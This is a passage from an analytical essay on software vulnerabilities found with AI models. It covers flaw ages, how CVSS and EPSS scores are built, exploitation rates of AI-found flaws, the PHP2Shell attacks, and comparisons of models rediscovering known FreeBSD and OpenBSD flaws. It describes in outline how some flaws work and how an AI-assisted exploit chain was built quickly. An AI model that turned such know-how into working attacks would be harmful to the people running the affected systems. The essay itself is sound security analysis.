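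The third premise is also somewhat doubtful. A fuzzer that checks for memory errors could have triggered the flaw without detecting it if the browser opened the file normally, but for a renderer that was not allowed to access it.

The flaw's age is also less surprising in a large batch. Vulnerabilities in Chromium, the code behind Chrome, lasted 758 days on average in the lifetime study by Alexopoulos and colleagues. On an exponential curve with that average, about one flaw in 520 lasts 13 years or more. Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in Chrome 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 releases combined. A batch of that size should contain about two flaws that old. This estimate is rough because it extends the curve far beyond most of the data.

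Those 1,072 security bugs also give reason to doubt the first premise. Chrome had years of fuzzing, a large security team and a programme that pays outsiders for reports, yet it still contained all these bugs that a new approach could help expose. The earlier scrutiny had removed many of the flaws that older methods were good at finding, but evidently not most of Chrome's flaws.

### A reporter's first vulnerability

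A flaw in an obscure target can be easy to find. *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026) describes how a CyberScoop reporter with no coding experience found one in six hours using two free AI models. The flaw was in WPIDE, a plugin that lets WordPress administrators manage files and edit code. More than 40,000 sites use it. An outside organisation validated the report within 24 hours, and the flaw received a CVE number. CyberScoop's summary of the article calls the flaw critical, though Otto doubted that it would become the next major security scare.

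The flaw was a cross-site request forgery. An attacker lures a logged-in administrator to a malicious page, which makes the administrator's browser send a command to the website. The website carries out the command because it appears to come from the administrator. WordPress programmers can prevent this by requiring a secret token with each command. One way to look for such flaws is to list the commands a plugin accepts and check whether each requires a token, which is routine work for somebody who knows the rule. The AI models explained the rule to Otto along the way.

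Otto wanted software that people used and trusted but that thousands of researchers hadn't already examined, which ruled out Linux. A free model suggested WordPress plugins, and then plugins that handle files. Much of the skill therefore lay in knowing where a search would take little effort, and the model provided that knowledge.

As with the EPICS search, the six-hour figure comes from one success, and novices who found nothing would have had less reason to publish an article. Otto also did not spend six hours on curl with the same models, a comparison that would have shown how much the choice of target mattered.

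Obscure software isn't always neglected either. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-57766* (2026) lists an earlier cross-site request forgery flaw in WPIDE, published on 2 July, four months before a beginner found another.

### Fame as a guide to exposure

A target's fame is a better guide to how many people a flaw could affect than to how hard the flaw was to find. Stenberg estimates that curl runs in thirty billion installations, including phones, cars, televisions and kitchen appliances. A flaw in curl could therefore affect many people, but it exposes only the installations that use the faulty feature in a dangerous way.

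Exploiting curl's high-severity flaw requires the victim to upload about 135 kilobytes to a server that the attacker controls, and curl has to accept the server's certificate. If, as an illustration, one installation in a million ever did this, 30,000 would be exposed, fewer than the number of sites running WPIDE. The attacker would also need detailed knowledge of the victim's system, and Stenberg expects that most attempts would just crash curl. The WPIDE flaw has its own requirement, that a logged-in administrator open the wrong page.

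Wide use also slows repairs. In a 2026 post, *There's a libcurl.dll in my system32*, Stenberg describes a call with a large American power company that had found an outdated copy of curl's library on its Windows machines. The company asked him to update it, but he couldn't, because another application had installed it and only that application's maker could safely replace it. Thousands of Windows programs use the library. A famous component can therefore remain exposed on machines whose owners don't know it is there.

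Billions of users don't provide much scrutiny by themselves, because hardly any of them read the code. Curl's maintainers were so overloaded that they accepted no vulnerability reports throughout July 2026. Stenberg has asked companies that depend on curl to help fund more developers, but he doesn't expect much to change.

### What an exploit's price measures

The price paid for a flaw might be a better measure of difficulty than the target's fame, because buyers and sellers have money at stake, but two programmes show the problem with using price this way.

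Before curl closed its reward programme in late 2025, it had paid just over $90,000 for 81 discoveries in seven years, or about $1,100 each, according to AISLE. Google paid $250,000 for a single submission about Chrome, more than 200 times as much. Both curl and Chrome are famous, so the rewards clearly reflect something besides fame. But Google paid for a full chain, a working attack that combined three flaws to get from a web page to running code outside the sandbox. Its price reflects the damage such an attack could do and the work of building it, as well as the difficulty of finding the flaws.

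The time needed to build such a chain has also fallen much faster than one would expect a published price to change. *Zero to Calc in Six Days* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2026) describes how the security company XBOW built the winning chain in six days in August 2026, after its first submission had taken two months. XBOW estimates that before language models, a team of four would have needed six to nine months, or 24 to 36 person-months. These are the company's own figures, and the six days are calendar time, which doesn't account for the number of people or the computing involved. Still, Google had set the reward in April and would have paid the same $250,000 for a chain that took nine months.

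A sale puts an upper limit on difficulty, because a seller who expected the work to cost more than the reward would normally not have started, but it puts no lower limit, since the seller may have found the flaw in an afternoon. An unclaimed reward is more informative. If a company offers $250,000 for a year and nobody claims it, the attack probably costs more than that for anyone who knows of the offer and would rather take the reward than sell elsewhere.

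Sellers also accept publicity in place of money, which distorts prices most for famous targets. curl's disclosure policy now rules out any reward, yet the project has confirmed more vulnerabilities since the payments stopped than in the seven years before. AISLE alone has found 35 curl CVEs and uses them to advertise its scanning service. A price of zero therefore doesn't mean that finding a curl flaw takes no effort, because the finder can still use it for marketing.

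After outside reports surged in early 2026, Google changed its reward programme to steer researchers towards bugs that its own tools are less likely to find, according to Help Net Security. Rewards set this way should track difficulty more closely than fixed payments for each kind of damage, but they would track only how difficult a bug is for Google's tools to find.

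## Severity labels and what attackers exploit

A severity label such as "high" or "critical" rates the damage an attacker could do with a flaw. It doesn't measure how hard the flaw was to find and is a poor predictor of whether attackers will use it. Records of real attacks are better evidence of risk, but they build up slowly, and there are usually none when a discovery is announced.

### How a CVSS score is built

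Most severity labels come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, or CVSS, which rates a flaw from 0 to 10. FIRST, an international association of security teams, maintains it. A score of 0.1 to 3.9 is labelled low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 or more critical. Version 4.0 came out in November 2023, but many organisations still use version 3.1, whose arithmetic is easier to follow.

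A rater using version 3.1 answers eight multiple-choice questions. Four are about carrying out the attack: whether it works over a network, whether it depends on conditions outside the attacker's control, whether the attacker needs an account, and whether a victim has to do something. Three are about the damage to confidentiality, integrity (whether an attacker can change data) and availability. The last asks whether the damage can spread beyond the vulnerable component. Each answer has a fixed value, and if the damage doesn't spread, the formula is:

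impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *I*)(1 − *A*)]

exploitability = 8.22 × *AV* × *AC* × *PR* × *UI*

The score is the sum of the two, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw, which lets an attacker crash a machine over the internet but not read or change anything on it, would get these values:

| Question | Answer | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (*AV*) | over a network | 0.85 |
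| Attack complexity (*AC*) | low | 0.77 |
| Privileges required (*PR*) | none | 0.85 |
| User interaction (*UI*) | none | 0.85 |
| Confidentiality (*C*) | no loss | 0 |
| Integrity (*I*) | no loss | 0 |
| Availability (*A*) | high loss | 0.56 |

The OpenBSD flaw has an impact of 3.60 and an exploitability of 3.89, so its score is 7.5, or high. The 17-year-old FreeBSD flaw from the same announcement gives an attacker complete control of a server, so it would get 0.56 for each of the three kinds of damage and a score of 9.8. Carlini and colleagues called the FreeBSD flaw relatively simple and the OpenBSD one quite subtle, so the flaw that was probably easier to find has the higher score.

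None of the eight questions is about finding the flaw. The one called "attack complexity" is about how hard it is to attack a machine once the flaw is known. The formula also doesn't include how likely an attack is or how many machines are exposed, so a flaw in a program with twelve users can score 9.8. CVSS has optional questions about whether exploit code exists and about the circumstances of a particular organisation, but most published scores leave them out.

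### One flaw, several scores

A single answer can change the severity label. To trigger the OpenBSD flaw, an attacker has to send a number within a narrow band. A rater who counted that as high complexity would use 0.44 instead of 0.77, which would lower the score to 5.9, or medium. "Low" seems the better answer because the attacker chooses the number, but a reasonable rater could hesitate.

In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024) asked 196 CVSS users to score descriptions of common kinds of flaw. The participants answered several of the scoring questions inconsistently, even for some of the most widespread kinds. In a follow-up survey, 59 participants scored the same flaws again and 68% of them gave different severity ratings than before, so differences in training or interests don't fully explain the disagreement.

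### Whether attackers choose the high scores

In *Comparing Vulnerability Severity and Exploits Using Case-Control Studies*, Allodi and Massacci (2014) tested whether high CVSS scores predict attacks. They used the case-control method, which medical researchers had used in the 1950s to link smoking to lung cancer. They compared flaws that attackers had used with otherwise similar flaws, and checked how many in each group had a high score. They concluded that fixing flaws just because they had high scores was equivalent to choosing flaws at random. Published exploit code was a much better warning sign, and an exploit for sale on the black market was better still.

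FIRST also runs the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, or EPSS, which estimates the probability that attackers will try to exploit a given CVE in the next 30 days. FIRST's researchers trained this statistical model on records of past attack attempts. Its inputs include the supplier, the kind of flaw, the time since publication and whether exploit code is public. FIRST compared the two systems on 139,473 CVEs that had both scores on 1 October 2023. Attackers tried to exploit 3,852 of them in the next 30 days.

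| Rule | Flaws to fix | Share of these that attackers tried | Share of all attacked flaws included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix everything | 139,473 | 2.8% | 100% |
| Fix CVSS 7 or higher | 80,024 | 4.0% | 82% |
| Fix EPSS 10% or higher | 3,735 | 65% | 63% |

The CVSS rule does 1.4 times as well as choosing at random, mainly because more than half of all flaws score 7 or higher. The EPSS rule does about 24 times as well as random choice, although it misses more than a third of the attacked flaws. EPSS has an advantage in this comparison because it was trained on the same kind of attack records that FIRST used to judge it. Both sets of records omit attacks that sensors can't detect.

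A list of known exploited vulnerabilities, or KEVs, records flaws for which there is evidence of a real attack, rather than predicting which flaws will be attacked. CISA keeps one, and VulnCheck keeps a longer one. A recent risk-based CISA directive tells agencies to prioritise flaws by evidence of exploitation, how easily attackers can automate the attack, technical impact and public exposure, with deadlines as short as three days.

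EPSS and KEV lists help little on the day of a discovery announcement. EPSS only scores flaws that have a CVE number, and nearly all the flaws in Anthropic's April announcement were still secret. Anyone who understands a flaw, however, can give it a severity label immediately.

### Who labels the flaws that AI finds

In April, Claude Mythos Preview assigned the first severity labels to its own bug reports. Professional reviewers under contract to Anthropic read 198 of those reports and agreed exactly with its rating in 89% and were within one level in 98%, according to Carlini and colleagues.

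Those rates are high, but raw agreement can be misleading when most items have the same label. If the model rates 90% of reports "high" and the rest "critical", and a reviewer assigns labels at random in the same proportions, they will agree on 82% of reports on average (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Most of the April reports may well have had the same label, because Anthropic sent only the most severe findings to reviewers. Agreement would also be higher if the reviewers saw the model's rating before choosing their own.

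The model did worse on a larger sample in May. Anthropic reported that outside firms, and in a few cases its own staff, had assessed 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real flaws but confirmed only 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical, which means they downgraded almost a third of the real flaws to medium or low. The May test was also easier to pass, because a flaw that the model called critical and the reviewer called high still counted as confirmed.

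Anthropic allowed for this in its totals. The model had rated 6,202 findings in open-source code as high or critical, and the company estimated that nearly 3,900 would hold up.

Curl's maintainers were much harsher. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that an automated email on 5 November reported 45 vulnerabilities that Anthropic's scanning service had found in curl. The service rated one medium and 44 low.

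| Maintainers' verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The five include the one the service had rated medium. The completely wrong report recommended a change that would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

Curl's maintainers found a real problem in 41 of the 45 reports (91%), almost the same share as the 90.6% that Anthropic's reviewers judged valid. But the maintainers disagreed with the service about whether those problems were vulnerabilities. Stenberg concluded that the reports were high quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities".

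Selection probably explains much of the difference. Anthropic's reviewers saw findings from the top of the severity scale, drawn from many projects. Curl received everything the service considered a vulnerability, and 44 of the 45 findings were at the bottom of the scale, one step above "not a vulnerability". If "none" counts as a level, the service was within one level of curl's verdict in all 45 cases, better than the 98% in April, but it matched the verdict exactly in only four. A one-level error between high and critical changes how soon people install a patch, while one between low and none determines whether there is a security advisory at all.

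Curl's maintainers had also decided to gradually tighten the standard for a "low" rating, and they now treat more of the unlikely cases as ordinary bugs. Some of these 36 might have received CVE numbers a year earlier. The stricter standard can't be the whole explanation, because ordinary bugs made up 80% of this batch but only about 43% of all the vulnerability reports curl received earlier in 2026.

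Maintainers also know things that an outside reviewer may not. VulnCheck lists questions they can answer, such as whether an attacker can reach the faulty component and whether the problem lies outside the project's security boundary, meaning the set of dangers the project promises to protect against. A reviewer who knows only the code may base the rating on the worst possible outcome. Curl's maintainers consider how people use the program, but they also have a reason to prefer a lower label, since every confirmed vulnerability means an advisory and more work.

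Stenberg rejects CVSS for a similar reason. In a 2025 post, *CVSS is dead to us*, he argued that no single numerical score fits all the ways people use curl, which runs in billions of very different installations. The project instead labels each flaw low, medium, high or critical, based on what its security team knows about curl. If a project publishes no CVSS score, however, other organisations add one. CISA gave 9.1 to a curl flaw the project had rated low, then later reduced the score to 3.4. The flaw could leak a password, but only if the user kept passwords in a certain file, left part of an entry in it blank and let curl follow redirects to other sites.

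Curl's approach also has a drawback, because readers have to trust the people who chose a single word such as "low". A CVSS score comes with the eight answers behind it, so a critic can see which one to dispute.

### Fourteen exploited flaws out of 1,061

Records of exploitation don't depend on severity labels. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, VulnCheck researcher Garrity (2026) combined two lists of flaws credited to AI, one of Anthropic's discoveries and one from a research group at Berkeley. There was evidence that attackers had used 14 of the 1,061 flaws, or 1.3%. Garrity compared this with a general rate of 1.4% for the first half of 2026 and concluded that AI-found flaws are not inherently more likely to be exploited.

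The two percentages are not quite the same measure. The 1.3% is the share of a group of flaws that attackers have used. The 1.4% is the number of flaws added to VulnCheck's KEV list during the half-year, 495, divided by the number of CVEs published in the same period. Many of the 495 came from earlier years. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), the full version of the study, gives the delay between the publication of each CVE and the first evidence of exploitation:

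| Delay | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before publication or within a day | 116 | 23% |
| 1–31 days | 75 | 15% |
| 32–365 days | 156 | 32% |
| 1–2 years | 56 | 11% |
| 2–4 years | 37 | 7% |
| More than 4 years | 55 | 11% |

At least 148 of the 495 flaws had been public for more than a year, so they can't be among the CVEs published in the first half of 2026. Removing them leaves at most 347 out of about 35,000, or roughly 1%. By this comparison, attackers used AI-found flaws slightly more often than others, assuming the 1,061 were about as recent as the rest.

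With only 14 cases, though, the difference could easily be chance. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 0.7% to 2.2%, which includes everything from half the general rate to one and a half times it. The study is good evidence against a claim that attackers exploit a tenth of AI-found flaws within months, but it doesn't show whether such flaws are somewhat more or less dangerous than others.

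A falling ratio of KEVs to CVEs doesn't mean falling risk either. The number of KEVs added rose by 10% from the previous half-year, but the ratio fell because the number of CVEs rose by 45%. If AI tools doubled the number of published flaws and attackers kept exploiting the same number, the ratio would halve but victims would be no better off.

The products on the list also show that prestige matters little to attackers. Content management systems, which people use to run websites, accounted for a third of the 495 flaws. Many of these were in WordPress plugins, like the one in which a reporter found their first vulnerability. Network devices such as firewalls made up almost 14% and operating systems nearly 9%, according to CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026).

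Part of that third reflects where people look for attacks. Two companies that protect WordPress sites, Patchstack and Wordfence, were the first to report exploitation of 90 of the 495 flaws, while CISA was first for 19. Garrity links the rise in recorded exploitation since 2024 to such companies assigning more CVE numbers to plugin flaws. VulnCheck's decoy machines recorded attacks on 61 of the 495, only 12 of which were on CISA's list. A flaw may therefore be missing from a KEV list because nobody attacked it or because nobody was in a position to notice.

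### From 23,019 findings to two exploited flaws

Garrity tracked Anthropic's discoveries separately. By May, the company had counted 23,019 candidate findings. Its public ledger had 1,611 entries, 126 of the findings had become published CVEs, and attackers had exploited one. Together, these numbers seem to show that almost none of the candidates posed a real threat.

Most of the shrinkage had nothing to do with danger. Candidates had to wait for human review before Anthropic reported them, and reported flaws had to wait for maintainers. The Cloud Security Alliance noted that by 22 May Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 findings to 281 projects, which had patched 97 of them. Attackers normally can't use a flaw known only to its finder and maintainer, unless someone finds it again. The 126 public CVEs are therefore a much better denominator than 23,019, and give a rate of one in 126, or 0.8%.

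Garrity's complaint about the ledger was fair. It had not grown since its launch, and more than 150 findings had passed the deadline by which Anthropic's own policy said it would publish them. The dashboard and VulnCheck's later count give newer figures:

| | May to July 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate findings | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
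| Published CVEs | 126 | 442 |
| CVEs with evidence of exploitation | 1 | 2 |

The share of reported flaws with a known patch doubled, from 6% to 12%. In November, less than half a percent of CVEs had evidence of exploitation. At a general rate of 1%, about four or five of 442 flaws would be exploited, so two is low, but chance could plausibly explain the difference.

### Reasons not to conclude that AI finds are low-risk

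As with Garrity's November count, defenders found these flaws and reported them privately, so one would expect few attacks even if the flaws were very dangerous. The figures are therefore weak evidence that AI-found flaws pose little risk.

The general rate also includes many other flaws that finders disclosed in the same way, so the comparison would be more useful if it covered only flaws that had a patch on the day of publication.

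Evidence of attacks also lags behind disclosure. Of the 495 flaws in VulnCheck's study, 61% had been public for more than a month before anyone recorded an attack, and 30% for more than a year. Many AI-found flaws had been public for only weeks when Garrity counted them. CyberScoop reports that the main AI search programmes began partway through the period: Anthropic's Project Glasswing in April, and Microsoft's MDASH and OpenAI's Daybreak in May. Microsoft's monthly security update then fixed a record 206 vulnerabilities in June and 622 in July.

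In July there was also an AI discovery that attackers exploited, but it came too late for the study to include. Wiz's *Exploitation in the Wild of wp2shell* describes two flaws in WordPress itself that the security company Searchlight Cyber found with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Together, the flaws let an attacker without an account take over a standard installation, and attackers soon used them to install backdoors on servers.

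The list of AI-attributed flaws has another gap that more time won't fill, because it relies on finders publicly crediting an AI system, which criminals have no reason to do. In Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026), John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, said that for every zero-day his team could trace back to AI, there were probably many more. That is an expert's guess, but a flaw that attackers find with AI and use in secret will either be missing from the records or appear among the flaws not credited to AI.

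### More code execution, faster attacks

Hultquist's group, Google Threat Intelligence Group, published *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) on 30 September. The study concluded that AI was measurably changing the pace of discovery and exploitation and the types of flaw that people find. Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*, reported that AI-found flaws were more likely than others to allow remote code execution, in which an attacker runs commands on someone else's machine over a network. The headline of a Russian report on the study, Antipov's *ИИ меняет поиск уязвимостей* (2026), put the share of AI-found flaws that allow this at half.

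Google's finding about what an attacker could do with the flaws is consistent with VulnCheck's result, which covers what attackers have been seen to do. Attackers likewise ignore many flaws with high CVSS scores.

It also doesn't show that AI systems naturally tend to find worse flaws, because people choose what the systems look for. Anthropic's April tests, for example, concentrated on memory errors, a classic route to remote code execution. Finders also prioritize their most serious discoveries when reporting. Human researchers working under the same instructions might have produced a similar mixture.

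Google's figures on exploitation are less reassuring than VulnCheck's. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Google counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in those eight months, against 127 in all of 2025, a rise of two thirds in the monthly average. VulnCheck found that the number of flaws exploited within a month of publication had held steady at about 200 per half-year since 2024. Google's count covers two additional busy months. The standards of evidence also differ, since VulnCheck listed 495 exploited flaws in six months and Google listed 141 in eight.

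Google attributed the rise to attackers turning known flaws into working attacks more quickly, rather than to a surge in new zero-days. Its researchers suggested that attackers may find it easier to have a language model compare a program before and after a patch than to search for an unknown flaw. If so, sorting flaws by who found them misses much of the risk from AI. VulnCheck's comparison counts a flaw as ordinary if a person found it, even if an AI system turned it into an attack.

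### The PHP flaws of October 2026

On 21 October the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that runs on nearly 70% of websites, patched two flaws together known as PHP2Shell. An attacker could use them to take control of a web server without a password. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* reports that the security company Calif found one of them using GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Wiz independently found both. OpenAI then spent two months coordinating the response with PHP's maintainers, security companies and others.

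The usual proxies all appear in coverage of the PHP flaws, and they are no more consistent than in earlier cases. Sabin's *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (2026) describes the flaws as decades old. But OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) lists the affected versions as 5.4.0 to 8.5.11, and the earliest of these came out in March 2012, less than 15 years before. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* mentions a two-year-old bug that had stumped developers before researchers using AI turned it into working exploits in two weeks. If developers had known of it as an ordinary bug for those two years, then a verdict like curl's, which classed 36 bugs as ordinary, may also turn out to be wrong, even if it is right about every attack the maintainers can think of.

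PHP's maintainers scored the main flaw 9.2 on CVSS 4.0, while the security company watchTowr gave it 10.0. A flaw that gives an attacker complete control of one machine, with no password or other obstacle, scores 9.3 on that scale, so watchTowr probably also counted damage to other systems. Both scores are rated critical, so the difference would not have changed anybody's response.

Amazon's honeypots, which imitate vulnerable machines to record attacks, detected attempts to exploit the flaws on 17 October, four days before the patches were released (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*). Details of the flaws had leaked, according to OffSeq, whose own honeypots recorded suspicious requests about 16 hours before the release. CISA added both flaws to its KEV list on 26 October.

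GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) reports 209,276 attack attempts on the company's sensors from 414 internet addresses between 21 and 28 October. GreyNoise confirmed only two successes, or about one per 105,000 attempts. Both came from the same address on the last day, after the flaws were already on CISA's list. The rate doesn't show how safe a real server was, because attackers often send requests that could never work, and some sensors can't be compromised at all. But it is consistent with the opinion of Wiz's researchers, quoted by Sabin, that an attack needed "an exceptionally complex chain of steps".

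By the end of the month, the headline of SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* was accurate as far as anyone knew. But on 28 October, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that attackers linked to China had used the flaws to compromise 24 firewalls in four countries and had breached a network linked to the US government. Many firewalls use PHP for their control pages, and someone who controls a firewall has a way into the systems behind it. A few successful attacks can therefore do great harm.

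More breaches may emerge. In Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* (2026), the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly said that confirmed breaches usually come to light weeks or months later. Google's VirusTotal had counted more than five million internet addresses running PHP, and O'Reilly stressed that many were unmaintained or used versions too old to receive a patch. Two months of preparation probably reduced the damage to well-run sites but could do little for those machines.

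Including the two PHP flaws in VulnCheck's study would have raised the number of exploited AI-found flaws from 14 to 16, and the rate from 1.3% to 1.5%. Two exploited flaws in a plugin with a few hundred users would have raised the rate just as much.

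## Whether a weaker system would have found the same thing

A baseline comparison checks whether a discovery shows that a new model is an advance, by giving an older, cheaper or widely available system the same task. For a fair comparison, the tester has to hold five things equal, or at least report how they differed:

- the code supplied, because one function is far easier to search than an operating system
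- the hints, because naming the kind of mistake can do most of the work
- the budget, in money or computing time
- the number of tries, because the same model often gives different answers to the same question
- the counting of false alarms, because a model that calls everything vulnerable never misses a flaw

A comparison usually can't give two models both the same budget and the same number of tries, because a cheaper model gets more tries for the same money. Hacktron's *Why Mythos doesn't matter for us* gives an invented example of a large model that finds a flaw 90% of the time and a small one that finds it 50% of the time for a tenth of the price. Ten runs of the small model cost the same as one run of the large one and have a 99.9% chance of finding the flaw at least once (1 − 0.5^10). That assumes the small model's failures are random. If it isn't capable of finding the flaw, all ten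 runs will miss it, and someone will still have to check the false alarms from all ten.

### Eight models and one function

The best-known baseline comparison concerns the 17-year-old FreeBSD flaw from Anthropic's April announcement. To check the signature on certain requests, FreeBSD's file-sharing server rebuilds the request's header in a 128-byte space. Fixed fields fill the first 32 bytes. The code then copies in the sender's credentials, which can be up to 400 bytes long, without checking that they fit the remaining 96 bytes. An attacker can therefore overwrite up to 304 bytes of other memory.

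Within two days of the announcement, Stanislav Fort, the founder of AISLE, reported in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* how small and cheap models performed on this code. He gave eight models the faulty function on its own and explained that it handled network data and that the sender controlled the length. Each model got one question and no tools. All eight found the overflow, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters (learned numbers) at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens.

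Results varied widely on the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw, which depends on two harmless-looking mistakes and a quirk of arithmetic. GPT-OSS-120b, a freely downloadable model that uses 5.1 billion parameters at a time, found the core of the flaw and proposed essentially the right fix. Kimi K2 found part of it. The other six models failed, including Qwen3 32B, which labeled the code secure after rating the FreeBSD flaw correctly. Fort's prompts also included hints, such as a suggestion to consider what happens when the numbers wrap around.

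Fort's first results didn't show whether the models could recognise safe code. A reader, Chase Brower, gave one of them the repaired FreeBSD function, and it still reported a vulnerability. Fort then ran six models three times each on both versions. They found the flaw in all 18 runs on the faulty version, but also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired version. Three of the models called both versions vulnerable every time. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right in all six of its runs.

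False alarms matter much more in a large search. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, ten of which are faulty, and a model flags all ten. If it also flags 1% of the sound functions, a reviewer has about 100 false alarms to check. If it flags two thirds of them, as in Fort's runs on the repaired code, the reviewer has 6,660. The rate on ordinary code should be lower than in Fort's runs, where the repaired function looked almost exactly like the faulty one and the prompt encouraged the models to find something.

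Many readers objected that spotting a flaw in an isolated function differs from searching an operating system. Fort had already acknowledged this, calling the results an upper bound on what the models would do unaided. He argued that a well-designed system, including Anthropic's, narrows the search before the model looks closely. But Anthropic's system narrowed the search to whole files, using the model's own ranking, and nobody told the model to consider wraparound.

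AISLE sells AI scans, so Fort's conclusion that "the moat is the system, not the model" is also a sales argument. But he published the full transcripts and added the embarrassing results on repaired code to the original post.

### From one function to a whole kernel

Fort's fuller reply was a program called nano-analyzer, which sends every file in a project through the same steps. One call to a model produces a briefing on the file, another looks for flaws, and several further rounds are meant to filter out false alarms. Fort describes two tests of it in *System Over Model*.

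The first test used only the 1,653-line file that contained the FreeBSD flaw. Six models found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs, and in 17 of 18 runs on the repaired file they did not report it. That is a large improvement on 12 false alarms in 18, and it supports Fort's claim that the surrounding system matters. However, the result for the repaired file excludes any false alarms unrelated to this flaw.

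In the second test, a very cheap model, GPT-5.4-nano, examined about 35,000 files of the FreeBSD kernel in ten hours. Hundreds of findings passed the filtering, and Fort reviewed the 30 to 40 with the highest confidence scores. Several were real, including a memory error about 26 years old. The weekend's experiments cost under $100 in total.

Fort doesn't report that the kernel-wide search rediscovered Anthropic's flaw. He argues that nano-analyzer examines each file separately, so scanning a whole directory gives the same result for a file as scanning it alone. That is true of detection, but a reviewer who reads only the top 40 findings will miss a flaw that ranks 200th.

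In *System Over Model, Tested*, the independent researcher clearbluejar ran nano-analyzer on about 50 FreeBSD files with two models that fit on a single consumer graphics card. Neither reported the flaw at first. Gemma 4 31B invented a length check that wasn't in the code. GPT-OSS-20b identified the flaw in one of three review rounds, but the finding was voted down.

Both misses were partly bad luck. Gemma found the flaw in all 17 repeat scans of the file, and GPT-OSS-20b kept the finding in 11 of 14 repeat reviews. The false alarms were more persistent. Only one of the 30 findings from Gemma's first run was a real defect. clearbluejar then added a step to check whether an attacker could reach the supposed flaw, which cut the 30 findings to five. The known flaw passed this step in all five trials.

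Two security companies reached almost opposite conclusions about larger models. For *Needles and haystacks* (2026), Semgrep gave five models the whole faulty file, eight times each. No run produced a complete explanation of either the FreeBSD or the OpenBSD flaw as its main finding. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, the public model that preceded Mythos Preview, found both flaws in all three tries. GPT-5.4 found the FreeBSD flaw every time but never found the OpenBSD flaw.

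Part of the disagreement comes from how much code each model had to consider at once. Vidoc had the model divide the file into chunks, then gave each chunk to a separate agent. The FreeBSD flaw was in chunk 30 of 42, so one agent received little more than the faulty function. Semgrep's models also did better with single functions. Opus 4.6 identified at least two of the three parts of the OpenBSD flaw in all eight tries.

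The chunks don't explain the FreeBSD results. Even when given only the function, Semgrep's best models kept describing a "bypass" that relied on rounding up the length, instead of the plain overflow. The faulty function has no length check to bypass, so Semgrep may have mistakenly tested the repaired version, which doesn't contain the overflow.

| Test of the FreeBSD flaw | Code supplied | Runs that found it | False alarms |
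|---|---|---|---|
| Fort, first post | the function | 18 of 18 | 12 of 18 runs on repaired code |
| Fort, nano-analyzer | the file | 13 of 18 | 1 of 18 runs on repaired code |
| clearbluejar | about 50 files | 0 of 2 at first | 29 of Gemma's 30 findings |
| Semgrep | the file | 0 of 40 | not counted |
| Vidoc Security | the file, in chunks | 6 of 6 | not counted |

In Vidoc's tests, the youngest of three flaws was the hardest for the models. Both models found the 17-year-old FreeBSD flaw, one found the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw, and neither fully reproduced the 16-year-old FFmpeg flaw.

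### Older models on whole codebases

Apart from nano-analyzer's search of the FreeBSD kernel, the tests above used flaws whose location the testers already knew. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic avoided this problem by comparing several generations of Claude on a search of the entire Linux kernel. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* (Lynch, 2026) describes the method, based on a conference talk. For each source file, a short script told the model that it was playing a security game and suggested that it look at that file.

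The search with Opus 4.6 found several flaws that an attacker could use over a network. In the oldest, one computer locks a shared file and gives the lock's owner a 1,024-byte name. When a second computer asks for the same lock, the server writes a 1,056-byte refusal into a 112-byte space. Carlini said he had never found a flaw of this kind before.

Lynch dates the flaw to March 2003, but the code change he quotes is from 22 September, which makes the flaw about 22 and a half years old. The programmer wrote in a note that 112 bytes was large enough for the operations handled at that time and promised to add locking later, so the flaw may not have been exploitable until after that date.

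Carlini repeated the search with two older models, Opus 4.1 (about eight months old) and Sonnet 4.5 (about six), and they found only a small fraction of what the newer model had. This is good evidence of rapid improvement, since the same person searched the same enormous target. It would be stronger if it included the number of confirmed flaws per model and the cost of each search. Carlini also had several hundred crashes that he had not yet had time to check.

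Carlini and colleagues report numbers for a similar comparison. They ran Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points in about a thousand open-source projects, and graded the worst crash each model could cause. In the two lowest grades, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each caused about 250 to 275 crashes, while Mythos Preview caused 595. Crashes are easy to verify, so false alarms are less of a concern than in a test that relies on written reports.

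The models had the same number of tries, but those tries may not have cost the same. Fort guessed that Mythos Preview would cost five times as much per token as Opus 4.6. If that is right and the runs were equally long, the same money would have paid for five Opus tries at each entry point. Nobody has published how much of the gap those extra tries would close.

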